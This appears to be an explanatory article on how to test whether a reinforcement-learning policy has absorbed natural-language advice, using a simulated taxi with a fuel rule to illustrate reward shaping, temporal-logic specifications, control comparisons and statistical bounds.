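# Checking that a trained policy has absorbed advice given in natural language

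## What it means for a policy to absorb advice

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn more of a numerical reward, through trial and error. People have long wanted to help such systems with advice in words. In 1959, John McCarthy described the "Advice Taker", a program that could learn from what people told it. By the early 1980s, researchers had divided the task into five steps, which *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists: receive the advice, represent it internally, convert it into a usable form, integrate it into what the agent knows, and judge its value. In practice, the last three steps often happen together in a single training process. That process produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with no obvious sign of how the advice affected it.

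### A taxi with a fuel rule

The example used throughout is a simulated taxi from *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026). The taxi moves on a five-by-five grid and has to complete two jobs, each time picking up a passenger at one place and dropping them off at another. Its tank holds 10 units of fuel. Every action away from the gas station burns one unit, leaving the station refills the tank, and an empty tank ends the run. A single job from the starting square uses a full tank, so the taxi must refuel at least twice to finish both jobs. The owner then advises the taxi never to carry a passenger when it has fewer than 4 units of fuel, because running out with a passenger on board would strand them.

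A state describes the situation at one moment. In the taxi example, it is ten numbers that include the fuel level, whether a passenger is aboard and how many jobs are complete. At each step the taxi takes one of six actions and receives a reward, which is a number. Gross's own networks need no reward because a language model writes their weights directly, but a taxi that learns by trial and error needs one. The simplest choice is 1 for completing the second job and 0 for everything else. The return is the sum of rewards over a run. Designers often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. A policy selects an action in each state, or gives each action a probability, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

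The training distribution is the situations that occurred in the policy's training and how often each occurred. For this taxi, it contains no state in which a third job begins, because the run stops after two. The advice's trigger cases are the situations where it applies and calls for a particular action. Here, those are the states in which a passenger is aboard or about to board and the fuel is close to 4.

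### How words enter training

A learning algorithm cannot add a sentence to a reward or a weight, so most methods first convert the sentence into something else. Whether the words are still present when the policy runs matters a good deal for checking the result. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, sort the whole field by when language takes effect. A critique in the prompt redirects one episode without changing the model, but feedback trained into the weights affects everything the model does afterwards.

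One conversion produces a shaping reward, which is extra reward computed from the advice and added to the task reward. In the best-behaved version, somebody (these days often a language model) gives each state s a score Φ(s), called a potential, and a step from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If states where the taxi carries a passenger on 3 units have a low score, the taxi loses reward on entering such a state and regains it on leaving. Over a whole run, with the score set to zero where the run ends, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and which no policy can influence. The extra reward therefore cannot change which policies are best. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies this classical result to scores from a language model. In its three-state test problem, even misleading scores 10 to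 20 times the size of the task reward did not change the best policy.

That guarantee limits the effect of good advice as well as bad. If following the fuel rule lowers the taxi's return, a potential-based shaping reward cannot make the fully trained taxi follow it. The advice can still speed up or slow down learning, and it may affect which policy the taxi learns when several tie for the highest return.

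The guarantee is also easy to lose. Rewards that a language model writes without the difference form can change the optimal policy. Hounwanou and colleagues' formula scores states against a current subgoal, and its terms cancel exactly only while that subgoal stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier case, a 2015 scheme for turning arbitrary advice into potentials. The scheme was said to preserve the optimal policy, but later researchers showed, in theory and by experiment, that it can alter it. Their replacement leaves the reward alone, applies the advice directly when the agent picks an action, and reduces the advice's influence to zero over time. A policy trained with a shaping reward or with fading advice of this kind no longer needs the advice once training is finished.

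Advice can also be turned into behaviour for the agent to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes a short program of conditional rules. The program attempts the task, and its successful runs are used to pre-train the agent's network. During later training, the agent acts at random with probability ε/2, takes the program's action with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The program's influence falls as ε shrinks. The agent also tends to start with the program's mistakes and has to unlearn them. The finished policy runs without the program or the text of the advice.

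Other policies read the text while they act. Robot policies commonly take an instruction as part of their input. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes a game-playing agent with a set of tips. One part of the agent selects the tip that best fits the current state, and another acts on it for the next several steps. Because the text stays in the input, a tester can edit it and see whether the behaviour changes. Hounwanou and colleagues' controller combines two approaches, learning from a shaping reward and also reading its current subgoal at run time.

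For a large language model, whose policy maps a prompt to a reply, the advice often comes as criticism. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a model answer, obtain a critique, let the model revise its answer after seeing the critique, and then train it to give the revised answer from the original prompt alone. Context distillation, as Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLVF*, does much the same with a standing sentence such as "Always be nice!" The model answers with the sentence in its prompt and is then trained to give those answers without it. Rules that people wrote can be absorbed in a similar way, when a language model uses them to generate training data and the resulting model can run without the rules in its prompt.

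### Conformance, attribution and generality

Advice counts as absorbed only if three separate claims hold. Conformance means the policy acts as the advice says in the situations tested. Attribution means it acts that way because of the advice and would not have done so without it. Generality means it also acts that way in situations unlike those of training. The taxi can satisfy any one of these claims and fail the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

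If the taxi keeps at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carries someone, in every run the owner watches, it shows conformance. But it may keep that much only because the quickest route happens to pass the pump at the right moments. Attribution then fails, because a taxi trained without the advice would take the same route, and generality fails, because moving the pump would break the habit. This is plausible, since four of the six networks that language models wrote for Gross's two-job task, with no mention of the fuel rule, already kept it.

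Attribution can hold by itself when advice changes a policy's behavior in only some situations. Suppose an unadvised taxi keeps carrying passengers until it is down to its last unit of fuel everywhere on the grid, while an advised taxi turns back to refuel in the western half but still runs low in the eastern half. The advice caused the western detours, but a tester will still find violations on ordinary runs, and the detours may disappear on a larger grid.

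The oddest case is a policy that has generality without the other two properties. On the grid where it was trained, the taxi has learned a tight route that leaves it with 3 units of fuel and a passenger aboard, which breaks the rule. On an unfamiliar grid it has no such route, so it refuels at every opportunity, and this happens to satisfy the rule. It would do this even without the advice, so a tester who tried only new grids would wrongly conclude that the policy had absorbed it.

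### How a policy falls short while the return stays high

The clearest failure is a policy that solves the task but ignores the words. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied four robot policies that read an instruction and are meant to handle the object it names. On one set of simulated tasks, all four succeeded in more than 98% of trials with the usual instructions. When the researchers kept the scene the same but named a different object that was visible and within reach, the policies still went for the original object in between 86.5% and 98.3% of trials.

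A short argument in *APT* (2026), a paper on robot policies of this kind, explains why training permits this. Write v for what the robot sees, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. Suppose that the scene nearly determines the instruction, so that the uncertainty left about ℓ once v is known, the conditional entropy H(ℓ|v), is at most some small number ε. The instruction cannot add more information about the action than that, so

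H(a|v) − H(a|v, ℓ) ≤ ε.

These two entropies are the lowest training losses possible without the words and with them. A policy that never uses the instruction can therefore come within ε of the best loss, and because it is also simpler, training tends to favour it. The problem is worse for the taxi. If its input contains the same sentence of advice in every run, ε is zero, and using the sentence doesn't lower the loss at all. A similar problem can arise when a language model is trained with critiques of its answers. Song and colleagues point out that the usual objective for training over several turns would remain well defined if meaningless tokens replaced the feedback, so a model might learn to ignore the feedback.

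A policy may also follow the advice only on the training distribution. For example, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answers correctly when the question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, while Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers under label A only. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions under label B fell from 0.40 to zero, because training had selected Alice.

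In the mathematical model behind the experiment, all the weight moves to whichever component policies earn the most on the training distribution, and their behaviour elsewhere has no effect. Among components that tie, one that starts with more weight increases its lead. The researchers designed this model to fail, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The same logic applies to a taxi that watches its fuel for two jobs and stops watching at the third, because training on two jobs does not favour a taxi that keeps watching.

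A policy can also apply advice too broadly. Stephan and colleagues found that a model with feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its prompt tends to apply it where it is irrelevant. They trained the model to change its replies where the feedback applies and keep its original replies elsewhere, including on prompts that only look related. This cut the overreach by 30%, and the model followed the feedback about as well. A taxi policy with the same fault would refuse to move with fewer than 4 units even when the cab is empty. It would pass every test where the advice applies, so a tester would catch the fault only by including cases where it doesn't.

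Finally, the reward can override the advice. Verma, Kharkwal and Kambhampati (2022), in *Advice Conformance Verification by Reinforcement Learning agents for Human-in-the-Loop*, trained a simulated humanoid to walk and advised it to prefer standing straight, which did not match the reward for walking. Their method learns how much weight to give the advice in each state. The agent's learned reward ranked bent postures above straight ones, contrary to the advice. Yet the final return came close to the optimum, so an adviser who saw only the return could easily have believed that the agent had adopted the advice, and even credited the advice for the success.

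With a reward of 1 for the second completed job and no discounting, every taxi on the grid that finishes both jobs has a return of exactly 1, whether it absorbed the fuel rule, never used it, will drop it at the third job, or makes pointless trips to the pump. Discounting doesn't reliably distinguish these taxis, because a slightly lower return could come from a careful detour for fuel or from clumsy driving.

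### Advice and constraints

A departure from advice should not always be scored as a failure, because advice, unlike a constraint, does not forbid any behaviour. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues note that an unsound constraint can eliminate the optimal policies, while advice is a recommendation that may be incomplete or of poor quality. Suppose the taxi's threshold were raised from 4 units to 10. Hardly any ride could comply, since every action away from the pump burns fuel. The new rule would prevent ordinary jobs if it were a constraint, but a well-trained taxi should ignore it if it is only advice.

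In Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, advice affects which unexplored moves the agent tries first. The agent eventually tries every reachable move, so in a deterministic world it converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is bad. In one of their grid worlds, the agent was advised to fetch a key and then go to a door, and it soon learned a policy that did so. It then moved on to the optimal policy, but more slowly than it would have without advice. Testing whether the policy follows the advice could therefore give different results at different points in the same training run.

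An agent can also reject advice in some situations and keep it in others. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), people advise an agent that plays Mario. One example is the tip to jump right on meeting a coin, which works if the coin is to the right and fails if it is to the left. The agent tries the advised action a set number of times in each situation and then relies on experience, so it keeps following the tip only where it works, which should not count as partial disobedience.

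So a check has to report rejection as a separate finding, along with how much reward would have been lost by following the advice. If the taxi breaks the 4-unit rule where keeping it would have lost a job, the owner learns that the advice and the reward conflict, and can revise one of them. If keeping the rule would not have reduced the reward, there was no good reason to break it, and the policy probably never absorbed the advice. An owner who cannot accept rejection in either case, because a passenger's safety depends on the rule, should impose the rule as a constraint.

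## Turning a sentence of advice into a testable claim

The taxi owner's advice, never to carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel, leaves open what counts as a violation. The taxi might reach a passenger's destination on 3 units and drop them off a moment later. It might follow the rule for two jobs and break it on a third, or break it once in a thousand rides. The owner has to decide which of these count as violations before anyone runs the test, because a tester who decides afterwards can make almost any policy pass.

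### Taking the sentence apart

The tester first splits the advice into five parts. The trigger is the condition that makes the advice relevant, and the required behaviour is what the policy should then do. Scope is the range of tasks, places and times that the advice covers. Exceptions are situations within that range where the adviser doesn't want the advice to apply. Strength is how far the adviser will let the policy depart from the advice, and for what reasons. The table shows these parts for the fuel rule and for the emoji feedback from Stephan and colleagues.

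| Part | Never carry a passenger on fewer than 4 units | "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A passenger is aboard or about to board, and the fuel may fall below 4 before the drop-off | The user wants an email to the boss |
| Required behaviour | Refuel in time, or leave the passenger waiting | Write the draft without emojis |
| Scope | The two jobs on the training grid; perhaps later jobs and other grids | Emails; perhaps text messages too |
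| Exceptions | Unclear | Unclear |
| Strength | "Never" | Probably always |

The adviser has to specify what the advice leaves out, including how strictly it applies, which usually takes a number. If the advice "always" holds, one genuine violation refutes the claim. "Usually" needs a rate, such as 95% of the cases where the advice applies. "Unless costly" needs a threshold. The owner might excuse a taxi for ignoring the advice if following it would lose a job, but not if following it would only add two squares to the drive.

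The tester then asks the adviser to judge some concrete cases. Suppose the taxi has a passenger and 4 units of fuel, one square from the destination. The next move leaves it with 3 units and the passenger still aboard, which breaks the rule on a strict reading. An adviser who is worried about stranded passengers may well accept this, and the claim then needs an exception. In another case, the taxi picks someone up with 3 units left, beside the pump, and refuels at once. For an empty taxi with 2 units, the adviser should answer that the rule doesn't apply. The most useful cases are those where two plausible readings of the advice give different answers.

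Asking the adviser whether a formal version looks right may not reveal its faults. In *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), 62 people saw set-ups from a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a formal specification, and judged whether every plan that met the specification would win. They chose the right one of three possible answers 45% of the time. They did well on valid specifications but usually missed the fault in those that allowed a loss, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas in English made no measurable difference. Confirming a one-line fuel rule is an easier task, so the 45% figure doesn't apply to it, but advisers will probably still tend to approve what they are shown.

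### Four forms for the claim

The simplest target is a conformance rate, which measures how often the policy follows the advice when the advice applies. For the taxi, the claim could be "When a passenger is waiting and the fuel would fall below 4 before the drop-off, the taxi refuels in time in at least 95% of cases." A rate suits advice that usually holds, applies often, and requires behaviour that is easy to recognise.

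It makes sense to test the fuel rule by counting whole rides rather than individual states. In one of Gross's runs, a language model wrote a taxi network that chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of a set of possible states, yet always finished both jobs while keeping the fuel rule. The model then edited the network until it chose an optimal action in 98.4% of those states, but the edited network never finished both jobs while keeping the rule. Many of the states lay off the taxi's actual route, and one bad choice on the route is enough to make the ride fail.

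A set of rules is more specific about actions. The taxi's might be:

- If a passenger is waiting and the fuel would fall below 4 before the drop-off, refuel before picking them up.
- If a passenger is aboard and the rest of the ride would take the fuel below 4, go to the pump while the taxi can still arrive there with 4.

This form suits advice that recommends particular actions, and it suits policies that a person can read as rules. But it can be too narrow, because a taxi that followed the fuel rule by turning the passenger away would fail the first of these.

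In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) use rules both to give advice and to score the trained agent. The expert's advice lists preferred actions and, optionally, a condition. In the diving game Seaquest, one such rule is to move up whenever oxygen is low. For scoring, they had GPT-5 write a reference list of rules for near-optimal play and measured how far the agent's learned rules satisfied it, a score they call policy fidelity. In Seaquest, policy fidelity was 21% without advice, 44% with preferred actions alone, and 75% with conditions as well.

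Policy fidelity measures agreement with GPT-5's idea of good play rather than conformance to the advice. In an easy version of another game, Kangaroo, an agent that received no advice had a policy fidelity of 100%. The lists of reference rules are also short. A harder version of Kangaroo had four rules, so each was worth 25 points. To test whether a policy absorbed some advice, it would be better to list the adviser's own rules and score each one separately.

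The third form is a formula in temporal logic, which describes a whole run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) takes ordinary statements about a state, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators for time. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain the main ones: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote their advice this way. Getting a key and then going to a door becomes "eventually (at the key, and next, eventually at the door)". Gross's formula for the fuel rule is

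¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U (jobs_done = 2),

or "not (passenger and fuel below 4) until both jobs are done". The symbol ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and" and U for "until".

"Until" has a stricter meaning here than in conversation. The formula holds for a run if the taxi reaches a state where both jobs are done and, in every state before that, it was not carrying a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel. If the taxi never finishes the second job, the formula is false even if the taxi kept the fuel rule throughout, so the tester should record separately whether the taxi finished and whether it kept the rule.

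The formula also places no condition on anything after the second job, so a taxi could run low with a third passenger and still satisfy it. Gross found a similar problem with the formula for the task itself. It covered only two jobs, so it couldn't reveal that two of the six networks that always completed two jobs never completed a third.

An owner who wants the rule to hold indefinitely could use "always not (passenger and fuel below 4)" instead. That version covers the third job, but a taxi that stays parked all day also satisfies it.

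Formulas suit advice about order and timing, and advice that allows no lapses. Gross expresses the strength of advice by putting a probability bound in front of the formula. A bound of 1 means that the taxi must satisfy the formula with certainty, while a bound of 0.95 means that at least 95% of runs must satisfy it from start to finish. But within a run, a brief dip to 3 units of fuel counts the same as driving on empty. Signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that Manganaris and colleagues also describe, measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. For the fuel rule, this margin could be the lowest value of fuel minus 4 while a passenger is aboard. The section on model checking explains how software determines whether a formula holds.

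Sometimes a training method changes the specification during training. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) deals with specifications that are correct but too coarse to learn from. In one example, the agent has to pass through a region that contains a trap it can't leave, and the method shrinks the region to exclude the trap. Every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original, but the reverse isn't true. A tester should therefore score the policy against the original, because a policy that followed the advice by another route would fail the new one.

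Some advice fits none of these forms. Stephan and colleagues wrote 50 pieces of feedback themselves, but could check only 14 with simple rules, such as counting words. Most of the rest, such as advice to use more metaphors, required judgement, so they used GPT-4 for scoring. The target is then a rubric that describes what earns each mark. A rubric for the taxi might give 2 points for a ride that never drops below 4 units, 1 for a ride that drops below 4 when refuelling would have meant losing a job, and 0 for any other ride. This is more complex than advice that says "never" requires, but it would suit advice that says "unless costly". Whether a language model applies a rubric reliably is a separate problem, which arises again with written principles.

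### Translating English into temporal logic

Language models can now write the formula, but they still make many mistakes. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 5,900 English statements with known formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate at 69%, and GPT-5.5 scored 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. Some formulas were far more complicated than any advice a person would give, so the test may be too hard. But the best model's accuracy dropped to 48% when the statements were instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions.

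Results are somewhat better for requirements that people actually wrote. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six slightly older models on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at translating each. The models' first attempts were correct between 63% and 83% of the time. For most requirements, at least one of the five attempts was correct, but someone still has to recognise which one.

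A translator can also produce a formula with the right logical structure but match its terms to the wrong parts of the system. *GinSign* (2025) reports results for an earlier translator, Lang2LTL, in three simulated settings. Lang2LTL got the structure of every formula right, but when each term also had to match the correct part of the system, its accuracy fell to 74% for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue, and 39% for a warehouse. In the taxi's case, the translator has to work out that "passenger" means the variable for someone in the cab, not someone waiting at the kerb.

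Newcomb and Ochoa also counted the errors. The most common was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), followed by badly defined terms (29). In 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system violated the requirement. Their clearest example is a requirement that allows manual override except under two conditions. Models tended to write "if neither condition holds, override is allowed", which doesn't forbid override when one of them holds. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct. The same error could occur if a taxi owner says that the taxi may carry passengers except when it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. If the translator writes "always, if fuel is at least 4, carrying a passenger is allowed", a taxi that carries someone on its last unit still satisfies the formula.

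Automatic checks catch only some errors in translating advice into a formula. Software can confirm that a formula is grammatical, that some run could satisfy it, and that it isn't true of every run. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86% of a specialised translator's formulas passed all three checks, but only 28% had the intended meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) shows a similar gap for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Extra help with syntax and examples raised its share of grammatical formulas from 10% to 93%, but its share of correct ones only from 7% to 39%.

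If a correct formula already exists, software can test whether the new one is equivalent to it, though the test may not finish. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports an attempt to formalise 57 difficult hardware descriptions. About 9 translations were provably equivalent to the reference, 9 were provably different and 13 were ungrammatical. The remaining 26 or so ran out of time. Some of the 9 that differed may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous English.

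People also make mistakes when they write the formula by hand. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who had learned LTL, and found that they made most of their errors when translating English into logic. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and the audience didn't notice, though some of them knew the logic.

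Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English by fixed rules and asks the user to confirm it. They have not yet measured how many errors this catches, and Siu and colleagues' results suggest that users will approve too readily. A better use of the software is to generate several candidate formulas, find a run on which two of them disagree, and describe that run to the adviser. The adviser then only has to say whether the taxi did the right thing. It also helps to define the terms before translation starts, as Newcomb and Ochoa suggest, and to check every "if" by hand.

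### Testing where the advice doesn't apply

Stephan and colleagues sort their test prompts into three kinds to catch a policy that applies advice too broadly. In-scope prompts are those where the advice applies. Near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones in wording or subject, but the advice doesn't apply to them. Out-of-scope prompts are unrelated to the advice.

One example of feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. "Write a basic Queue class in Python" is in scope. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" is near scope, because it mentions Python but a snippet alone wouldn't answer it. "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" is out of scope. For the emoji rule, a request for an email asking the boss for Friday off is in scope, and a request for an email to a friend about the boss is near scope. For the taxi, an empty cab with 3 units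 of fuel is a good near-scope case, and an empty cab with a full tank is out of scope.

In near-scope and out-of-scope cases, the policy should act as it would have without the advice, so the tester needs a policy to compare it with. Stephan and colleagues used the original model. Across 100 pieces of feedback, they gave in-scope replies a positive score, up to 1, for following the feedback better than the original model's replies did. For all other replies, they measured how much they differed from the original model's, with 0 as the ideal.

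| Method | Following the feedback in scope | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Stephan and colleagues' training method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Their method greatly reduced overreach but lost some conformance. The last column averages near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, though a tester would want to see the harder near-scope cases separately. It also ignores the direction of each change, so chance differences between two replies add to the score. The figures come from a version of Mistral-7B and are no guide to how far current models overreach.

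In a later example from Golivand and colleagues, the advice itself was at fault. In the easy version of Kangaroo, where the player has to climb to the top, they advised the agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder. Training raised the estimated value of going up, and the agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again. Without this advice, it had learned to play almost optimally. The adviser might have seen that the advice needed a limit by first looking at a few concrete cases, including one where the agent has just come down a ladder.

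### Vacuous success and the number of trigger cases

A policy that never encounters the situation that triggers the advice cannot violate it. Its conformance is vacuous, so a report of "no violations" is not evidence that it learned the advice. The parked taxi is the extreme case. More often, the trigger is rare, and counting the many episodes without it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

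The choice of trigger can also cause the problem. Suppose the tester counts only moments when a passenger is aboard and the fuel is exactly 4. A taxi that has absorbed the advice and always refuels early will never reach such a moment, so the test produces no evidence about the best policy. A better trigger comes before the decision, such as a passenger waiting when the tank is too low for the ride. The tester can then count what the taxi chooses to do.

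Suppose 10,000 episodes contain 300 trigger cases, no more than one per episode, and the taxi violates the advice in none of them. If the true violation rate per trigger case is p, the chance of seeing no violation in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trigger cases.

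Dividing 3 by 10,000 instead gives 0.03%, which is a valid bound on how often a randomly chosen episode contains a violation. That bound is low partly because the trigger is rare. An owner who wants to know what the taxi does when a passenger is waiting and the tank is low should use the 1% bound. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trigger cases, and the quickest way to collect them is to start episodes in situations where the advice applies.

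The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases came from 40 long episodes, and the taxi tends to act the same way throughout an episode, it is safer to count them as 40 cases, which puts the bound at about 7%. In the worst case, the starting square, the grid and the policy's choices never vary, so the 10,000 episodes are one episode repeated.

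## Comparing policies trained with and without the advice

Suppose the advised taxi keeps the fuel rule on 94% of the rides where the rule matters. Whether the advice caused this depends on how often the taxi would have kept the rule without it, as four of Gross's six networks did. The tester can't learn this by watching the advised taxi more closely, and so needs a comparison policy, a second taxi trained in the same way but with the advice missing or altered. If the advised taxi keeps the rule more often than the second taxi, by more than chance would explain, that is evidence for attributing the difference to the advice.

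It is hard to train two policies in the same way except for the advice, because removing the advice usually removes other things with it. The advised policy may have had a longer input, extra reward at many steps, help from a language model, or simply more training. Any of these could change its behaviour even if the meaning of the advice had no effect. Training the comparison policy with altered advice, instead of none, keeps these extras and changes only the meaning.

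### What each comparison rules out

| Advice given to the comparison taxi | What a higher rate for the advised taxi rules out | What could still explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | The task reward alone produced the behaviour | Extra input, reward or computing that came with the advice |
| The fuel rule with its words scrambled | Extra input or extra capacity produced it | Any readable sentence might have helped |
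| An irrelevant rule of equal length, such as one about when to honk | Any readable sentence would have helped | Any mention of fuel might have helped |
| The opposite rule, such as "keep carrying passengers until the tank is empty" | Any mention of fuel would have helped | The opposite rule did harm and the real one did nothing |

The last row shows why a test with opposite advice also needs the unadvised taxi for comparison. If conformance is 94% with the rule, 92% with no advice and 60% with the opposite rule, most of the gap between the two advised taxis comes from the bad advice. The task reward can also hide the effect of opposite advice, because a taxi that loses reward whenever it runs out of fuel may unlearn the bad rule and end up with about the same conformance as the others.

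Altered advice has to go through the same conversion as the original. If a language model turned the fuel rule into a shaping reward, the same model should convert the altered rule with the same prompt, and the tester should check that the two rewards are of similar size. If a language model reads the advice, an irrelevant rule is a safer control than a scrambled one, because the model can probably still work out what "fuel 4 than carry fewer passenger never" means.

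*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a similar set of controls. A language model revises its answers under four conditions: no critique, one generic critique for every answer, critiques shuffled so that no answer gets its own, and the right critique. The generic critique shows how much a general request to improve helps. The shuffled critiques have the same source, style and overall content as the real ones, and differ only in being paired with the wrong answers. The paper applies these controls during revision, but a tester could train one model under each condition.

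Shuffling has also served as a control during training. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026), a language model learned words partly from images of scenes before and after an action. Because the images might help just by being present, the researchers also trained control models on the same images with the actions shuffled. All the models had the same design and settings and trained for 10,000 steps. The model trained on unshuffled actions beat its control in every comparison between runs with the same random seed.

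A tester can also scramble the advice by varying amounts. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a language model that receives text and 32 vectors from a chess network. The researchers retrained it repeatedly, each time replacing more of the vectors with ones from unrelated examples. The model always received 32 vectors, but its performance fell steadily towards that of a version given only the text. A steady decline is harder to attribute to chance than a single gap between two policies.

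Data and computing have to match too. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on maths problems. When every attempt at a problem failed, GPT-4o wrote a critique and the model tried again. Their 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 46.3% on eight benchmarks, against 39.6% for a model that learned only from whether its answers were right. But the critiques also gave the model access to GPT-4o. When the researchers spent about the same amount on GPT-4o and trained a model to imitate its answers instead, that model reached 44.1%. A comparison with the plain reward alone would therefore have credited the critiques with nearly 7 points, although imitating GPT-4o's answers gained more than 4 points over the same baseline.

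A random seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the data. Pairing each advised run with an unadvised run that has the same seed removes some of this randomness from the comparison, but not all of it, because the two taxis start to encounter different situations as soon as the advice changes one action.

### Text games without word meaning

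The best-known test of this kind comes from text adventure games, where a player reads a description of a scene and types commands such as "open trap". *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested whether these games require reading by using hashing to replace every description and command with a random vector. The same text always produced the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word produced unrelated vectors. The agent could therefore still recognise a situation it had met before, but could no longer tell what the situation was about or that it resembled another.

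Both agents trained on 12 games, with three runs per game. The hashed agent's final score averaged 0.25 of the maximum, and the agent with the real text averaged 0.21. The hashed agent did worse on only one game, Zork I (35.5 points against 39.4), and on another it scored almost twice as much as the agent with the real text.

The set-up made memorising easy, because each game supplied a list of valid commands and the agent was trained and scored on the same game with the same chance events. When the researchers varied those events, in a single trial per game, both versions averaged about 17%, so the repeated events don't explain why they scored about the same. Testing on a second game did separate reading from memorising. The researchers froze what agents had learned about text in Zork I and trained them briefly on the related Zork III. The hashed agent scored about 0.3 points, no better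 than an agent trained from scratch. An agent with extra training to recover each command from its effects scored about 1. The ordinary text-reading agent scored lower than the hashed one, so having real words in the input hadn't taught it anything that helped in Zork III.

A year later, Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, found a more mixed result on six of the games. They gave the text-reading agent an extra hashed code for its place on the map and what it had last seen elsewhere, which raised its average score from 0.28 to 0.36. Removing the parts of the network that read words then lowered the score to 0.21. Even when the agent had a perfect code for the true state of the game, removing those parts lowered its score from 0.37 to 0.22.

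Gu and colleagues conclude that meaning matters when there are very many possible descriptions and commands. The drop is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the hashed agent from 2021 scored 0.34 on the same six games without using word meanings. As Gu and colleagues point out, the earlier method hashed the scene, the inventory and the location separately, so two similar situations still shared part of their code. The later method hashed the whole state at once, so a detail such as a window left ajar changed the entire code. Much of the drop may therefore come from losing the overlap between similar states.

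These agents were small networks that began with no knowledge of English, so they are a poor guide to what a current language model does with a sentence. The method remains more relevant than the numerical results, and it also applies to agents that receive actual advice rather than descriptions of a scene.

Zhang and colleagues trained a game-playing agent that picks a tip for each stage of play. The game's instructions change from one episode to the next, so an agent can't win consistently by memorising. In the hardest version with fixed sentence order, their agent won 30% of games, while three rival agents won 23% or 24%. The rivals' similar scores could mean that an agent can win about 24% of games without using the instructions at all. Zhang and colleagues tried shuffling the sentences and removing parts of their method, but they didn't train an agent without the instructions, so it's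 unclear whether this is the case.

### Advice that leaves no trace

Sometimes a comparison finds no difference even though the advice worked. Theory predicts this for potential-based shaping rewards, which add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a step from state s to state s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the result in 1999.

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

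Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where r is the task reward, E averages over chance, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. With the shaping reward, the new values, written Q⁺, satisfy

Q⁺(s, a) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q⁺(s′, a′)].

Now try the guess Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). It lowers every action value in s′ by Φ(s′), so the last term falls by γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward. What remains is

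E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

so the guess fits. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one solution, so the guess must be the answer. (Where a run ends, Φ has to be zero.)

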